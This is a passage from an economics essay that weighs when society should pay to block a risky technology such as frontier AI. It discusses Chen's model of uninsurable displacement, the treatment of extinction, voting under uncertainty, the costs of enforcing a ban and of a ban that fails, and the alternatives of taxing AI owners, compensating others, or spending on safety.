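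Giving extinction a little extra weight has a large effect near the cutoff. If society regards extinction as twice as bad as the same expected number of separate deaths, Jones's cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the break-even cost rises from 1.6% of consumption to 41%. Data on wages and safety can't show whether two is the right multiple, because those data cover only risks that leave the rest of humanity alive.

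## When gains go to the owners and losses to everyone else

A technology can also make most people poorer without killing anyone, even as total output grows. If machines take over much of today's paid work, the income could go to the machines' owners. A model with one household standing for the whole society misses this, because that household receives everything the economy produces. If output is certain to rise, the household gains, so at any γ it would refuse to block the technology even if blocking were free.

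Chen therefore splits society into people who own the technology and people who don't, and asks whether the second group would block it. The paper is a preprint from April 2026, revised in July. AI agents generated all of it except the preface and most of one appendix, working from a specification in which Chen set out the arguments and the main parts of the model.

### Two groups and two outcomes

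One household represents the ordinary investors, who live on wages and on shares that anyone can buy. The other group, the AI owners, holds founders' stakes and other shares in AI companies that the household can't buy. The household starts with a share α of all consumption and the owners have the rest. Each year there is a probability p that AI productivity suddenly jumps. If people survive the jump, total consumption rises by a factor of 1+η, and one of two things happens to the household's share:

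- in the bad case, which has probability 1−q, it falls from α to φα, where φ is between 0 and 1;
- in the good case, which has probability q, it rises to α/φ, or to 100% if α/φ is larger than that.

Chen assumes the good case is more likely. In the numerical example, α and q are both 70%, and φ and η are both 0.5. The table converts the example into dollars for a household that now consumes $50,000.

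| | Today | Good case (70%) | Bad case (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | $71,400 | $107,100 | $107,100 |
| Household | $50,000 | $107,100 | $37,500 |
| AI owners | $21,400 | $0 | $69,600 |

The economy grows by half in both cases. For the household, the technology gamble X equals 2.14 in the good case and 0.75 in the bad case.

Only the bad case fits the usual worry that AI will enrich its owners at everyone else's expense. In the good case, the household takes the entire economy and the owners are left with nothing, which is hard to imagine. An owner with γ of 1 or more would pay almost anything to prevent that outcome. But the good case has little effect on the household's decision, as the calculations below show.

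### Why the household can't insure itself

If markets were complete, the household could agree in advance to give the owners part of its gain in the good case, in return for part of theirs in the bad case. Chen assumes this trade would leave the household with its original 70% of the economy either way, so its consumption would rise by 50% for certain.

The terms of such a trade would depend on what the household had to offer. At fair odds, the household in the example could exchange its gamble for a guaranteed $86,250, a rise of 72.5%. If the good case had a probability of only 50%, the rise would be about 45%. Insurance therefore doesn't automatically restore everyone's original share, and people with little to gain in the good case could afford less of it.

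The markets are incomplete because no one can buy assets that would pay off in the bad case. Chen takes this idea from *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012). In that paper's model, innovation exposes existing firms and workers to more competition, which cuts the firms' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Some of the gains go to people who will start firms later, and who can't sell insurance today because they haven't entered the economy yet. An early draft of the paper, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (2008), describes innovation as both good and bad for existing generations, since it raises total output but reduces their share of it.

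Some evidence supports this. Gârleanu and Panageas (2017), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, found that dividends on a constant investment in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than all dividends paid in the United States. This was largely because new companies kept joining the index and investors had to give up part of their existing holdings to own them. Families who were already billionaires in 2003 roughly doubled their wealth by 2016, while the total wealth of billionaires quadrupled, so most of the increase went to new billionaires. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2013), in *Winners and Losers*, also build a model in which investors in financial markets don't capture all the gains from innovation.

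However, this evidence doesn't show that existing investors became poorer. A gap of 2 points a year halves an investor's share of all dividends in about 35 years, but an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in the same time, so the investor's dividends stay about the same. Chen's bad case requires the household's share to shrink by more than the economy grows. Past innovation has done this to particular firms and trades, but the S&P 500 figures aren't evidence that it has done so to households in general.

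Investors can buy some private companies through private-equity funds, which pool many investors' money. Gârleanu and Panageas (2025), in a later version of their paper, explain why this gives only partial protection. Founders can't sell their whole firm, because outside investors want them to keep a stake in its success. Each fund also holds only some of the new firms. Since a few firms earn nearly all the profits, an investor may own a dozen start-ups and miss the one that displaces the other firms. Gârleanu and Panageas suggest that land and commodities are better protection, because old and new firms both need them.

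Shares in listed AI companies also help a little. Most of Chen's paper is about their price, and Chen argues that investors pay extra for them as partial insurance. With a 1% yearly chance of a bad jump and no extinction risk, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their dividends, and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. The household in the blocking example already owns AI shares, so the $37,500 its consumption falls to includes the returns on them.

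### When the household would block

In Proposition 3 of Chen's paper, a household that is risk-averse enough will block the technology if the bad case lowers its consumption (φ(1+η) < 1), even though total output is certain to rise. The same household would not block it if markets were complete.

Leaving out extinction, the first part follows from the break-even formula for a technology that may arrive in any year. The formula depends on the average

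M = q·X_good^(1−γ) + (1−q)·X_bad^(1−γ),

and the household wants a free block when M is above 1. Since X_good is above 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as γ rises. X_bad is below 1, so the second term grows without limit and eventually takes M past 1. With complete markets there is no bad case, and M is simply (1+η)^(1−γ), which is below 1 for any γ above 1.

Chen gives the decision only for γ = 10 and a blocking cost of 1%. The table below shows the break-even cost for other values of γ, calculated from Chen's other parameters (p = 1%, β = 0.96, normal growth of 2%) and assuming no extinction risk.

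| γ | κ* without insurance | κ* with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.9% | −4.8% |
| 4 | −0.6% | −2.1% |
| 6 | 0.3% | −1.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% | −0.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% | −0.4% |

The household without insurance would pay 1% of its consumption only if γ is at least about 8.8. Both that value and the switching point of 5.1 are above the range of 1 to 4 that the evidence on risk aversion supports. Chen uses a γ of 4, the top of that range, to explain the price of AI shares.

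The two halves of Chen's paper are less inconsistent than this suggests, because the share-price half includes no good case. If every jump were bad, the household with γ = 4 would pay 3.7% to block the technology. The probability of the good case matters as much as γ. If blocking were free, the household would choose it whenever that probability was below about 60% at γ = 4, or below 92% at γ = 10.

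The size of the good case matters much less. If the good case leaves the shares unchanged, so that the household and the owners both gain 50%, the γ at which the household wants to block the technology when blocking is free falls only from 5.1 to about 4.6.

A deeper loss makes a much larger difference. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen reasons that AI powerful enough to multiply output by ten would also replace far more labour, and assumes that the household's share of output falls to a twentieth of what it was. The household's consumption then halves in the bad case. With the good case still at 70%, the household would block the technology for free if γ were above about 2.7, and at γ = 4 it would pay 3.7% of its consumption to do so. Chen's conclusion is therefore plausible for an ordinarily cautious household, but only if the bad case is much worse than in the blocking example.

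The first part of the proposition also needs an upper limit on the blocking cost, because κ* can't exceed the worst possible loss. Chen omits this limit. In the example, a bad jump next year would leave the household with 75% of a consumption level that had grown by 2%, or 76.5% of today's consumption. If blocking costs more than 23.5% of today's consumption, the household wouldn't choose it, however risk-averse it is.

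### Extinction as the best possible outcome

Chen's example also includes a 5% chance that the jump kills everyone. The model gives extinction a utility of zero. With γ above 1, every living person's utility is negative and approaches zero only as consumption grows without limit. Extinction is therefore better, in the model, than life at any finite level of consumption.

With Chen's parameters and γ = 10, the household is willing to pay 1% for a block when the chance of extinction is 5%, but not when it is 15%. If the technology were certain to kill everyone, the household would agree to a block only if its consumption rose by 0.4% in return.

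The paper calls the zero a conservative choice because it makes the household less eager to block the technology. The choice is conservative for the uninsured household, which blocks the technology anyway. But the second part of the proposition claims that the insured household never blocks it, and the zero makes that claim too easy to prove. The written proof of that part compares only the outcomes in which people survive.

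The proof therefore establishes the second part only for a technology that can't cause extinction. Agents revised the draft 36 times against 25 automated tests, including a check of the theory, but didn't fix this gap. When Chen stopped the process, the only remaining complaints were that the proof of this proposition was too long and that the introduction wasn't clear enough.

The next table, also calculated directly, uses Jones's repaired utility function instead, with a year of life worth six years of consumption. It keeps Chen's 5% chance of extinction and the other parameters.

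| γ | κ* without insurance | κ* with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 13.2% |

The insured household now blocks the technology at all three values of γ, although it would gain 50% if it survived. Insurance lowers what the household would pay to block the technology by less than one percentage point, because no asset can compensate people who are dead. Incomplete markets can explain why people would block a technology that only threatens their income. When there is also a 5% chance of extinction, that chance accounts for nearly all of what they would pay.

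Chen suggests that some calls to slow or halt AI are a rational response to losses that people can't insure against, not merely fear of technology. This may be true of workers worried about their jobs, but the model doesn't explain such calls from people who worry mainly about extinction, and Chen offers no evidence on how many people belong to each group.

### Voters who don't know whether they will gain

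In Chen's model, everyone except the owners gains or loses together. But a change can also help some ordinary people and hurt others, and then it may fail even if nobody is risk-averse. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show this in *Resistance to Reform* with a vote on a reform, such as a tariff cut, in an economy with two industries.

Suppose 100 people in two industries vote on a reform. The 40 in the first industry will each gain 0.2 units of income. Of the 60 in the second, 20 will move to the first and also gain 0.2, while the other 40 will each lose 0.2. If everyone knew their own fate, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 workers in the second industry don't know which of them will be able to move. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing it, which is an expected loss of about 0.067. They all vote against the reform, and it fails by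 60 votes to 40.

The reform would have raised total income by 4 units, and everyone knew this. A representative household would have accepted the reform at any γ, because it would have received the total, which was certain.

Uncertainty can also help a reform to pass. In a second example, Fernandez and Rodrik suppose that 10 voters are sure to gain 0.3 units. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 has an expected gain of 0.015, so everyone votes in favour, although most of them will lose. Once the 70 losers discover who they are, they can vote to repeal the reform. If voters reject a reform, they don't find out who would have gained or lost, so they have no reason to change their minds later. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that the process favours leaving things as they are.

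They use this to explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening to trade, then became its strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it.

In *Resistance to Reform*, a reply with the same main title, Ciccone (2001) disputes the conclusion. Once a reform is in place, some of those who would have opposed it move into the industry that benefits, and then vote to keep it. Uncertainty can therefore allow a reform to pass, and to survive a second vote, even if it would have failed had everyone known whether they would gain or lose. Ciccone considers it realistic that a majority loses a little and a minority gains a lot, in which case the hope of being among the winners favours change.

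A new technology may well produce this pattern, with large gains for a few and small losses for many. But the hope of winning persuades risk-averse people less. If the numbers in the second example are fractions of each person's consumption, the 90 uncertain voters would reject the reform at any γ above about 1.5, by direct calculation. Fernandez and Rodrik also note that a larger reform makes risk-averse voters more resistant, because it increases the uncertainty.

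Allowing a technology is also harder to reverse than removing a tariff. A government can restore a tariff within months, but it can't easily remove a technology that firms have come to depend on, or make people forget how to build it. Voters who understand this have more reason to be cautious the first time, and they can't rely on a trial period to find out who gains.

### Unequal losses among ordinary households

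Chen's representative household is an average of everyone who isn't an AI owner, including programmers, nurses and pensioners. In the bad case, its consumption falls by 25%. That could mean that half of these households lose nothing and the other half lose 50%.

Nothing changes for the economy as a whole or for the owners, but each household now faces a larger risk. If nobody knows in advance which half they will be in, the γ above which households would block the technology if doing so were free falls from 5.1 to about 3.3, which is within the realistic range, even though the average loss is the same. At γ = 4, households would now pay 1.2% to block the technology, whereas before they would have paid 0.6% to have it.

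Workers could in principle insure one another against being in the unlucky half, since both the lucky and the unlucky would be parties to the agreement. Unemployment benefits and families provide some of this insurance, but private insurers rarely cover the loss of a whole occupation. In the 2017 version of Gârleanu and Panageas's model, existing investors similarly fail to share risk with one another, as well as with newcomers. Faster innovation benefits the typical investor when risk-sharing is close to perfect, but may hurt them if either kind of sharing fails.

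Chen also argues that households with a larger share of the economy have more reason to block the technology, because they have more to lose and less room to gain. The effect is small in the example. Raising the household's starting share from 50% to 90% lowers the γ at which it would block the technology if doing so were free from about 5.2 to 4.8. How losses are distributed within the group matters more than its starting share.

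### Whether compensation that nobody pays should count

Chen calls the technology "socially efficient" even though it may make the household poorer. The term refers to the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. In Chen's bad case, the owners gain about $48,200 per household and the household loses $12,500, so the owners could repay the loss and keep almost three quarters of their gain.

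In this model, a technology passes the test if total consumption rises. The test covers only jumps that people survive, so even a technology with a 99% chance of killing everyone could count as efficient. It also gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it. If an owner consumes ten times as much as a worker and both have γ = 2, an extra dollar raises the worker's utility 100 times as much as the owner's.

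Defenders of the test usually argue that almost every useful change hurts somebody, that exact compensation each time would be impractical, and that each person's gains and losses may roughly cancel out over many decisions. This argument is reasonable for a new railway or a change in building rules. It is much weaker for a single change that permanently lowers most people's income, because the gains from later decisions may not be large enough to make up for it.

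Without actual payment, passing the test therefore shows only that the technology produces enough for everyone to gain, which gives a household no reason to accept a loss. Fernandez and Rodrik similarly note that the reforms they study increase efficiency but would still leave some people worse off unless the government can make transfers that cause no distortion.

If the owners were certain to keep their promise to pay the $12,500, the household could never end up poorer than it is now, so it would refuse even a free block, whatever its γ. By direct calculation, without extinction risk, a household with γ = 6 would still refuse a free block if it thought the promise had at least a 29% chance of being kept. With γ = 10, the chance would have to be at least 81%.

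Fernandez and Rodrik warn that promised compensation may end after a reform, because those who gained may then be the majority and can vote to stop paying. After Chen's bad jump, most people would probably have lost out, so they could vote to tax the owners. But voting would help little if the owners lived in another country or had become influential enough to prevent the tax.

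## What a block costs, including waste and failure

Society should block the technology if the break-even cost κ* exceeds κ, the actual cost of a block. Economists have studied κ much less than κ*, and Chen assumes that κ is 1%. To estimate κ properly, one has to separate real costs from apparent ones, include the harm done by the taxes that pay for enforcement, and allow for the chance that the block fails.

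### Which costs count

A ban has many consequences, and only some of them belong in κ.

| Consequence of the block | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Inspectors' labour and monitoring equipment | κ |
| Damage done by the taxes that pay for them | κ |
| Harmless products and research that the ban also stops | κ |
| Lost privacy and freedom | κ, if anyone can put a price on them |
| Wealth and cures the technology might have brought | X |
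| Lost value of firms that expected to profit from it | X |
| Fines, compensation, and profits that move to other firms | Neither |

The enforcement jobs a ban creates are part of its cost, because the people who fill them could have been producing something else. Inspectors' wages are therefore a real cost, not just a transfer from taxpayers to inspectors.

Lost liberty is harder to measure. If households that consume $50,000 a year would accept official monitoring of their computers for $500 a year, the loss is 1% of consumption. But people's answers to such questions are unreliable, and some regard privacy as a right that no payment could replace. An analyst who has no credible price for this loss should leave it out of κ and describe it separately.

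Putting the technology's forgone gains into κ counts them twice and can reverse the decision. For the technology that is equally likely to double or halve consumption, κ* is 20% at γ = 2, so the household should accept a block that costs 5%. The technology would raise consumption by 25% on average. An analyst who adds this forgone gain to the 5% gets a cost of 30% and wrongly rejects the block, because the 20% already reflects the possible doubling. Without that possibility, κ* would be much higher.

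With AI, this mistake could be almost any size. Wachter contrasts a forecast that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years with the far larger gain that investors seem to expect. Productivity would have to rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 for current investment just to break even.

Counting transfers as costs can also reverse the result. If the ban that costs 5% of consumption moved profits worth 18% of consumption from one industry to another, adding the two would give 23%, again above the break-even cost.

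### Why a dollar of enforcement costs more than a dollar

Suppose a worker produces $50 an hour and pays 40% of it in tax, which leaves her $30. She would work one more hour a week for anything above $29. If the government raises the tax rate to 44% to pay for inspectors, she would keep only $28, so she would not work that hour. Society would lose $50 of output and she would gain free time worth $29 to her, a net loss of $21. Economists call this loss the excess burden of taxation. Other taxes have similar effects. Progress Ireland's *When is public spending worth it?* gives the example of a tax on buying a house, which leads people to move less often.

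If raising one unit of revenue costs society 1 + λ units, the largest enforcement budget that society should accept is

κ*/(1 + λ).

In the tenfold gamble at γ = 2, κ* is 8.3%. With λ = 0.3, the household can afford to spend about 6.4% of consumption on enforcement. If the ban also destroys harmless products worth 3% of consumption, 5.3% is left for enforcement and its excess burden, so the enforcement budget falls to about 4.1%. Compensation paid to the owners of banned equipment is a transfer, but if it equals 5% of consumption and comes from taxes, the excess burden adds 1.5 percentage points to κ.

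Bastani (2024), in *The marginal value of public funds*, reports that analysts usually multiply public spending by a factor between 1 and 1.5. For a proportional tax on income, Bastani derives

1 + λ = 1/(1 − ε·t/(1−t)),

where t is the tax rate and ε is the percentage by which taxable income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar they earn. Tax reforms in Sweden, Denmark and Finland suggest that ε is about 0.2. λ is then 0.15 at a tax rate of 40%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.43 at 60%. An older estimate from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, puts the excess burden of federal taxes between 14 and 52 cents per dollar, with an average of about 44 cents.

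These figures are unsettled because scholars disagree on both how to define the cost of public money and how large it is, according to an earlier version of Bastani's guide, *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*. The choice of tax also matters. Johansson and Kriström (2025) point out in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* that governments sometimes introduce a tax to reduce a problem, such as greenhouse gas emissions. A tax on hardware that the dangerous technology needs could both pay for inspections and discourage evasion.

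There is also an argument for leaving λ out. A government could avoid the excess burden by charging everyone the same fixed sum, which nobody can reduce by working less. Governments tax income instead because they want richer people to pay more. Bastani shows that if the tax system already strikes the best balance between equality and efficiency, the gain in equality from a small tax increase exactly offsets the loss in efficiency. A model with a representative household has no inequality to reduce, so including λ counts the efficiency loss from income taxes but not the gain in equality. It is safer to report the enforcement budget with λ at both zero and about 0.3.

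A constant λ doesn't work for very large budgets. At γ = 3, the household in the tenfold example would give up 68% of its consumption, which implies an enforcement budget of 53% at λ = 0.3. But if ε stays at 0.2 and the tax rate starts at 40%, revenue peaks at a rate of 83%, where the extra revenue, by direct calculation, is only about a quarter of present taxable income. A government can therefore reach its maximum revenue long before it reaches the household's break-even cost.

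### Blocks that may fail

Smugglers, secret laboratories or foreign governments may develop the technology despite a ban. Suppose the block works with probability s. If it fails, the household pays for the block and still faces the technology gamble. As before, M is the average of X^(1−γ), and γ is above 1.

1. Accepting the technology multiplies expected utility by M.
2. A successful block multiplies it by (1−κ)^(1−γ).
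3. A failed block multiplies it by (1−κ)^(1−γ)·M, because both the cost and the gamble reduce consumption.
4. At the break-even cost, accepting and blocking are equally good:

(1−κ*)^(1−γ)·[s + (1−s)·M] = M.

The table applies this to the tenfold gamble.

| Chance that the block works | κ* at γ = 2 | κ* at γ = 3 | κ* at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.3% | 68% | 79% |
| 90% | 7.4% | 56% | 52% |
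| 75% | 6.2% | 43% | 36% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 26% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 5% | 3% |

At γ = 3, the break-even cost is 68% for a block that is certain to work and 26% for one with a 50% chance of working. At γ = 4, even a 10% chance of failure cuts the break-even cost by a third. A more cautious household would pay less for an unreliable block because it worries most about paying for the block and suffering the catastrophe anyway. As γ rises without limit, κ* falls to zero for any block that isn't certain to work.

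The same formula limits how much extreme losses can raise κ*, which stays below 1 − (1−s)^(1/(γ−1)) however large M becomes. With an even chance of failure, the limit is 29% at γ = 3 and 21% at γ = 4. The fat-tailed example therefore assumes a block that is almost certain to work, since the household in it would pay 83% if consumption could fall to a thousandth of 1% of its present level.

When the catastrophe is extinction, however, the chance that a block fails can have little effect on what people would pay for it. Suppose a technology kills everyone with probability 20% and otherwise raises consumption tenfold. At γ = 2, with a year of life worth six years of consumption, the household would pay 32% for a block that is certain to work and 31% for one that fails half the time. If the block fails, the household's members are either dead or ten times richer, and the wasted money matters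 little to them in either case.

All these figures assume the cost continues after the block fails. If the block failed immediately and society could then stop paying, κ* in the tenfold gamble would stay at 68% however unreliable the block was. Most real bans fall between these two cases. A government can dismiss its inspectors and allow harmless products again, but it can't recover the research the ban prevented.

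Martin and Pindyck find that halving the frequency of a recurring catastrophe is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. At γ = 2, if society would pay 40% to eliminate the catastrophe, it would pay 25% to halve its frequency. Repeated losses compound, so the first reductions in frequency remove more harm than later reductions of the same size.

This result doesn't hold for a technology that arrives only once. For the tenfold gamble at γ = 3, with the earlier discounting and growth, the household would pay 29% to eliminate a 1% yearly chance of arrival, but only 12% to cut it to 0.5%.

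### Evasion and rival countries

If a ban works only when several countries all comply, s can be low even if each country is fairly reliable. If five countries each have an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 59%. At γ = 3, this lowers the break-even cost from 68% to 32%.

A country that stops alone may also miss some of the gains if its rivals succeed. Suppose rivals have an even chance of continuing. If they succeed, the country that stopped only doubles its consumption, and if they fail, everyone is still ruined. At γ = 3, this lowers κ* only from 26% to 25%. At γ = 2, κ* falls from 4% to −12%, so the country would refuse to stop alone even if stopping were free, although it would pay for a joint ban with the same chance of working.

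This gives governments a reason to negotiate before they act. Semafor reports that *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls for the United States and China to pause frontier AI research together.

Stricter bans are harder to evade but also block more useful activity. The essay *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that only a ban on hardware could work, because chips are the one physical bottleneck in the AI supply chain and people can use freely available models to get around other measures. Such a ban would also restrict harmless uses of the same chips.

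Suppose, using invented figures, that a narrow ban costs 5% of consumption and works half the time, while a hardware ban costs 25% and works 90% of the time. For the tenfold gamble at γ = 3, the hardware ban is as good as a guaranteed 54% of present consumption, compared with 40% for the narrow ban and 32% for no ban. The household should therefore choose the hardware ban, even though it costs five times as much as the narrow one. At γ = 2, it should choose neither ban.

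### When several catastrophes threaten

So far we have considered only the danger from the technology. Martin and Pindyck show that when a society faces several possible catastrophes, it can be wrong to avert all of them, even if averting each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

The household with γ = 2 that consumes 1 today and 1 later now faces two catastrophes. Each will halve its later consumption, leaving a quarter if it does nothing. The household would give up 40% of its consumption at both dates to avert one of them, compared with 33% if it faced only one. It would give up more because the other catastrophe makes it poorer later, so each unit of later consumption it saves is worth more.

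If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each passes the test on its own. The household's utility is −5 if it averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert exactly one. After paying for the first, it would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to avert the second, which is less than the 35% it costs.

Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule. For each catastrophe i, let wᵢ be the share of consumption that society would give up to avert that one alone, and let τᵢ be the cost. They convert both into utility:

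- Bᵢ = (1−wᵢ)^(1−γ) − 1
- Kᵢ = (1−τᵢ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should choose the set of catastrophes for which

(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ))

is largest. The benefits add up, but the costs multiply, because each further sacrifice comes out of consumption that earlier sacrifices have already reduced. Logarithmic utility is an exception, and there the ordinary test works for each catastrophe separately.

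Society can't find the best set by starting with the most valuable project and working down the list. In another of their examples, also with γ = 2, averting one catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Averting either of two others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. The first would be the best choice if society could avert only one, but the best plan is to avert the other two and accept the first.

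They also apply the rule to seven real dangers, using estimates they call very rough. At γ = 2, society should prevent pandemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms. It should not prevent earthquakes or a climate catastrophe, even though preventing a climate catastrophe is worth 4.8% of consumption and costs 4%. At γ = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

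These other projects raise the standard a technology ban has to meet. A society that already averts a set of catastrophes should add another project only if that project's B/K exceeds 1 plus the sum of the B values in the set. By calculation from Martin and Pindyck's estimates, a ban that costs 1% of consumption would have to be worth more than 1.4% of consumption at γ = 2 and more than 4.4% at γ = 4. These thresholds apply to what the ban would be worth if society averted none of the other dangers.

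The complication arises because society pays now, while the catastrophes come later. If a technology gamble starts today and is independent of the other dangers, the gamble and the cost of the block multiply consumption in the same years. The other dangers then cancel out of the break-even formula, so society can judge the block without considering them.

### Evidence from real and proposed bans

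Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the phase-out. Coal-fired plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. An earlier version by Jarvis and colleagues (2019) put the annual cost at about $12 billion.

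German GDP is roughly €3 trillion, so the published cost estimates come to about 0.1% to 0.3% of output a year. Most of that cost is the lost benefit of nuclear power, which produces electricity without smoke. That loss belongs in X in the break-even formula, but the study still helps estimate κ because it shows that the largest cost of a ban may not appear in any government budget or company account.

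Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think Germany's nuclear phase-out worthwhile. Risk aversion hardly changes this, because the potential loss is too small. If a rare accident permanently reduced German consumption by 5%, a household with relative risk aversion of γ = 3 would pay only about 8% more than the expected loss to prevent it.

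No published estimate of κ for halting frontier AI development appears to exist. Guthmann wrote in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (September 2026) that he had not seen great analysis even of the benefits a pause would forgo. Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ widely. Bove (2026) cites one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will add 1.5% to GDP over a decade, and one from Goldman Sachs that it could add up to three percentage points to productivity every year. Both forecasts describe gains from the technology, so they belong in X.

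The most detailed recent attempt is Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post that models a two-year international pause from the start of 2028. It predicts that the S&P 500 would immediately fall by 27.8%, and that the AI industry would lose future revenue with a present value of $112 trillion. The main assumptions are that

- the pause cuts spending on training AI by 90% and slows progress to a fifth of its normal rate;
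- regulation after the pause allows only half the progress that would otherwise occur;
- without a pause, financial markets would expect economic growth to rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040;
- robotics advances almost as fast as it would have done anyway.

The author calls some of these assumptions fairly arbitrary, and the results have weaknesses. The model's summary includes an implied loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, more than eleven times the value it gives for the whole S&P 500. The length of the pause also barely affects the loss, with shares falling by 27.5% after a one-year pause and 29.6% after a four-year one. Most of the predicted loss must therefore come from the announcement and the lasting regulation that follows.

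The $112 trillion is forgone revenue from AI, so adding it to κ would be double counting. A fall in share prices isn't a loss of consumption, because it partly reflects profits that would have come at the expense of other firms or workers. Bayesian Investor makes a minor assumption that the pause would slow other high-performance computing by 15%, because regulators can't perfectly separate harmless research from the research they want to stop. This is the number closest to κ, but Bayesian Investor doesn't convert it into a share of consumption.

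A permanent ban that slowed other research even slightly would be expensive. Suppose it reduced economic growth from 2% to 1.9% a year. With γ = 2, the formula for a change in growth gives a loss equal to a permanent 1.6% of consumption if the discount factor is 0.96, and 3.2% if it is 0.99. Both exceed Chen's 1%, before any spending on enforcement.

One percent of world consumption is about $650 billion to $700 billion a year, or around $80 per person, given that world GDP is roughly $120 trillion a year and households consume a little over half of it. In the United States, where GDP per person is around $86,000 (Stanford GSB, 2026), 1% of output is about $860 per person. Worldwide, the 1.6% loss from slightly slower growth would be equivalent to more than $1 trillion a year.

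## Whether transfers, delay or safety spending would do better

Blocking the technology may be a poor choice even if a household would pay 10% of its consumption for a block that costs 5%, because another policy might remove the same danger for less. The government could tax the technology's owners and compensate everyone else, spend money on making the technology safer, or delay it until people know more about it.

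### Taxing the owners

Chen considers a tax on the AI owners' consumption after a jump in productivity, with the proceeds going to the household that can't insure itself. A tax at rate τ takes a fraction τ of what the owners would have consumed. Administration, fraud and other losses use up a fraction ωτ of the revenue, so the household receives

τ(1 − ωτ)

of the owners' consumption. Waste therefore rises with the tax rate. With ω = 0.9, a 10% tax loses 9% of its revenue and a 30% tax loses 27%.

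Chen applies this to both versions of the bad case. In the milder version, output rises by half and the household's share of it halves. In the extreme version, output rises tenfold and the share falls to a twentieth of what it was. The table converts both into dollars. Chen reports the result of the 30% tax in the extreme version, and the other tax results are calculated from the formula.

| | Output rises by half | Output rises tenfold |
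|---|---|---|
| Household before the jump | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Household afterwards, no transfer | $37,500 | $25,000 |
| AI owners afterwards, before tax | $69,600 | $689,300 |
| Household with a 30% tax, ω = 0.9 | $52,800 | $176,000 |
| Tax that restores $50,000, ω = 0.5 | 19.9% | 3.7% |
| Tax that restores $50,000, ω = 0.9 | 22.5% | 3.8% |

In the extreme version, a wasteful 30% tax turns a 50% loss into a 250% gain. Chen concludes that explosive growth would make even very inefficient transfers worthwhile, although waste makes them ineffective in ordinary settings.

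The milder version doesn't support the second half of that conclusion. A tax of about 20% removes the household's whole loss, and even at ω = 0.9 the rate needed is only 22.5%, which wastes a fifth of the revenue. That waste is close to the excess burden of ordinary taxes. If raising a dollar costs taxpayers $1.30, 23% of that cost is waste. Transfers would fail in the milder version only if ω exceeded about 1.4, where a 36% tax would waste half its revenue.

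Waste can prevent transfers from fully compensating the household when it loses most of its share and output hardly grows. If output rises by only half and the household keeps just a twentieth of its share, its consumption falls to 7.5% of its former level. At ω = 0.5, the government would need a tax of 68% to restore the loss. At ω = 0.9, no tax could restore it, because revenue after waste peaks at a tax rate of 56%. At that rate, the household would have 65% of its former consumption, still far more than the 7.5% it would have without transfers.

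Chen's formula leaves out one cost that could matter more than waste. Owners who expect a heavy tax have less reason to build the technology, so the tax might make the jump smaller or later. That would have some benefit for a household that fears the jump.

### Why the promise has to be credible

The household decides whether to block the technology before it knows what will happen, so a transfer affects that decision only if the household expects to receive it. Chen suggests designing in advance transfers that would start automatically after a jump, but a later government might not pay them.

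In the extreme version, with γ = 4 and a 70% chance of the good case, a household that expected no transfer would pay 3.7% of its consumption to block the technology. If the government promised to restore its $50,000, the household would still choose to block the technology for free unless it thought the government had at least a 67% chance of paying. Raising the promise to $176,000 lowers that threshold only to 59%. A cautious household cares much more about whether the money will come than about how much it will be, so a government would do better to guarantee a modest transfer it can secure than to promise a larger one that people doubt.

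Transfers, like private insurance, don't help against extinction. With Chen's 5% chance that the jump kills everyone, a household with γ = 4 would pay 11.0% of its consumption to block the technology. A guaranteed transfer that removed the household's entire economic loss in the milder version would lower that only to 10.2%.

### Spending on safety

If a technology might kill people, spending money to make it less deadly could be better than blocking it, because society would keep the technology's benefits. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much of its income society should spend on reducing the danger.

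His argument starts from the official American value of life, about $10 million, which implies that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person, but the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, so it is reasonable to spread it over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives. This gives 5% to 10% of income a year. That figure is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, so the right amount to spend depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

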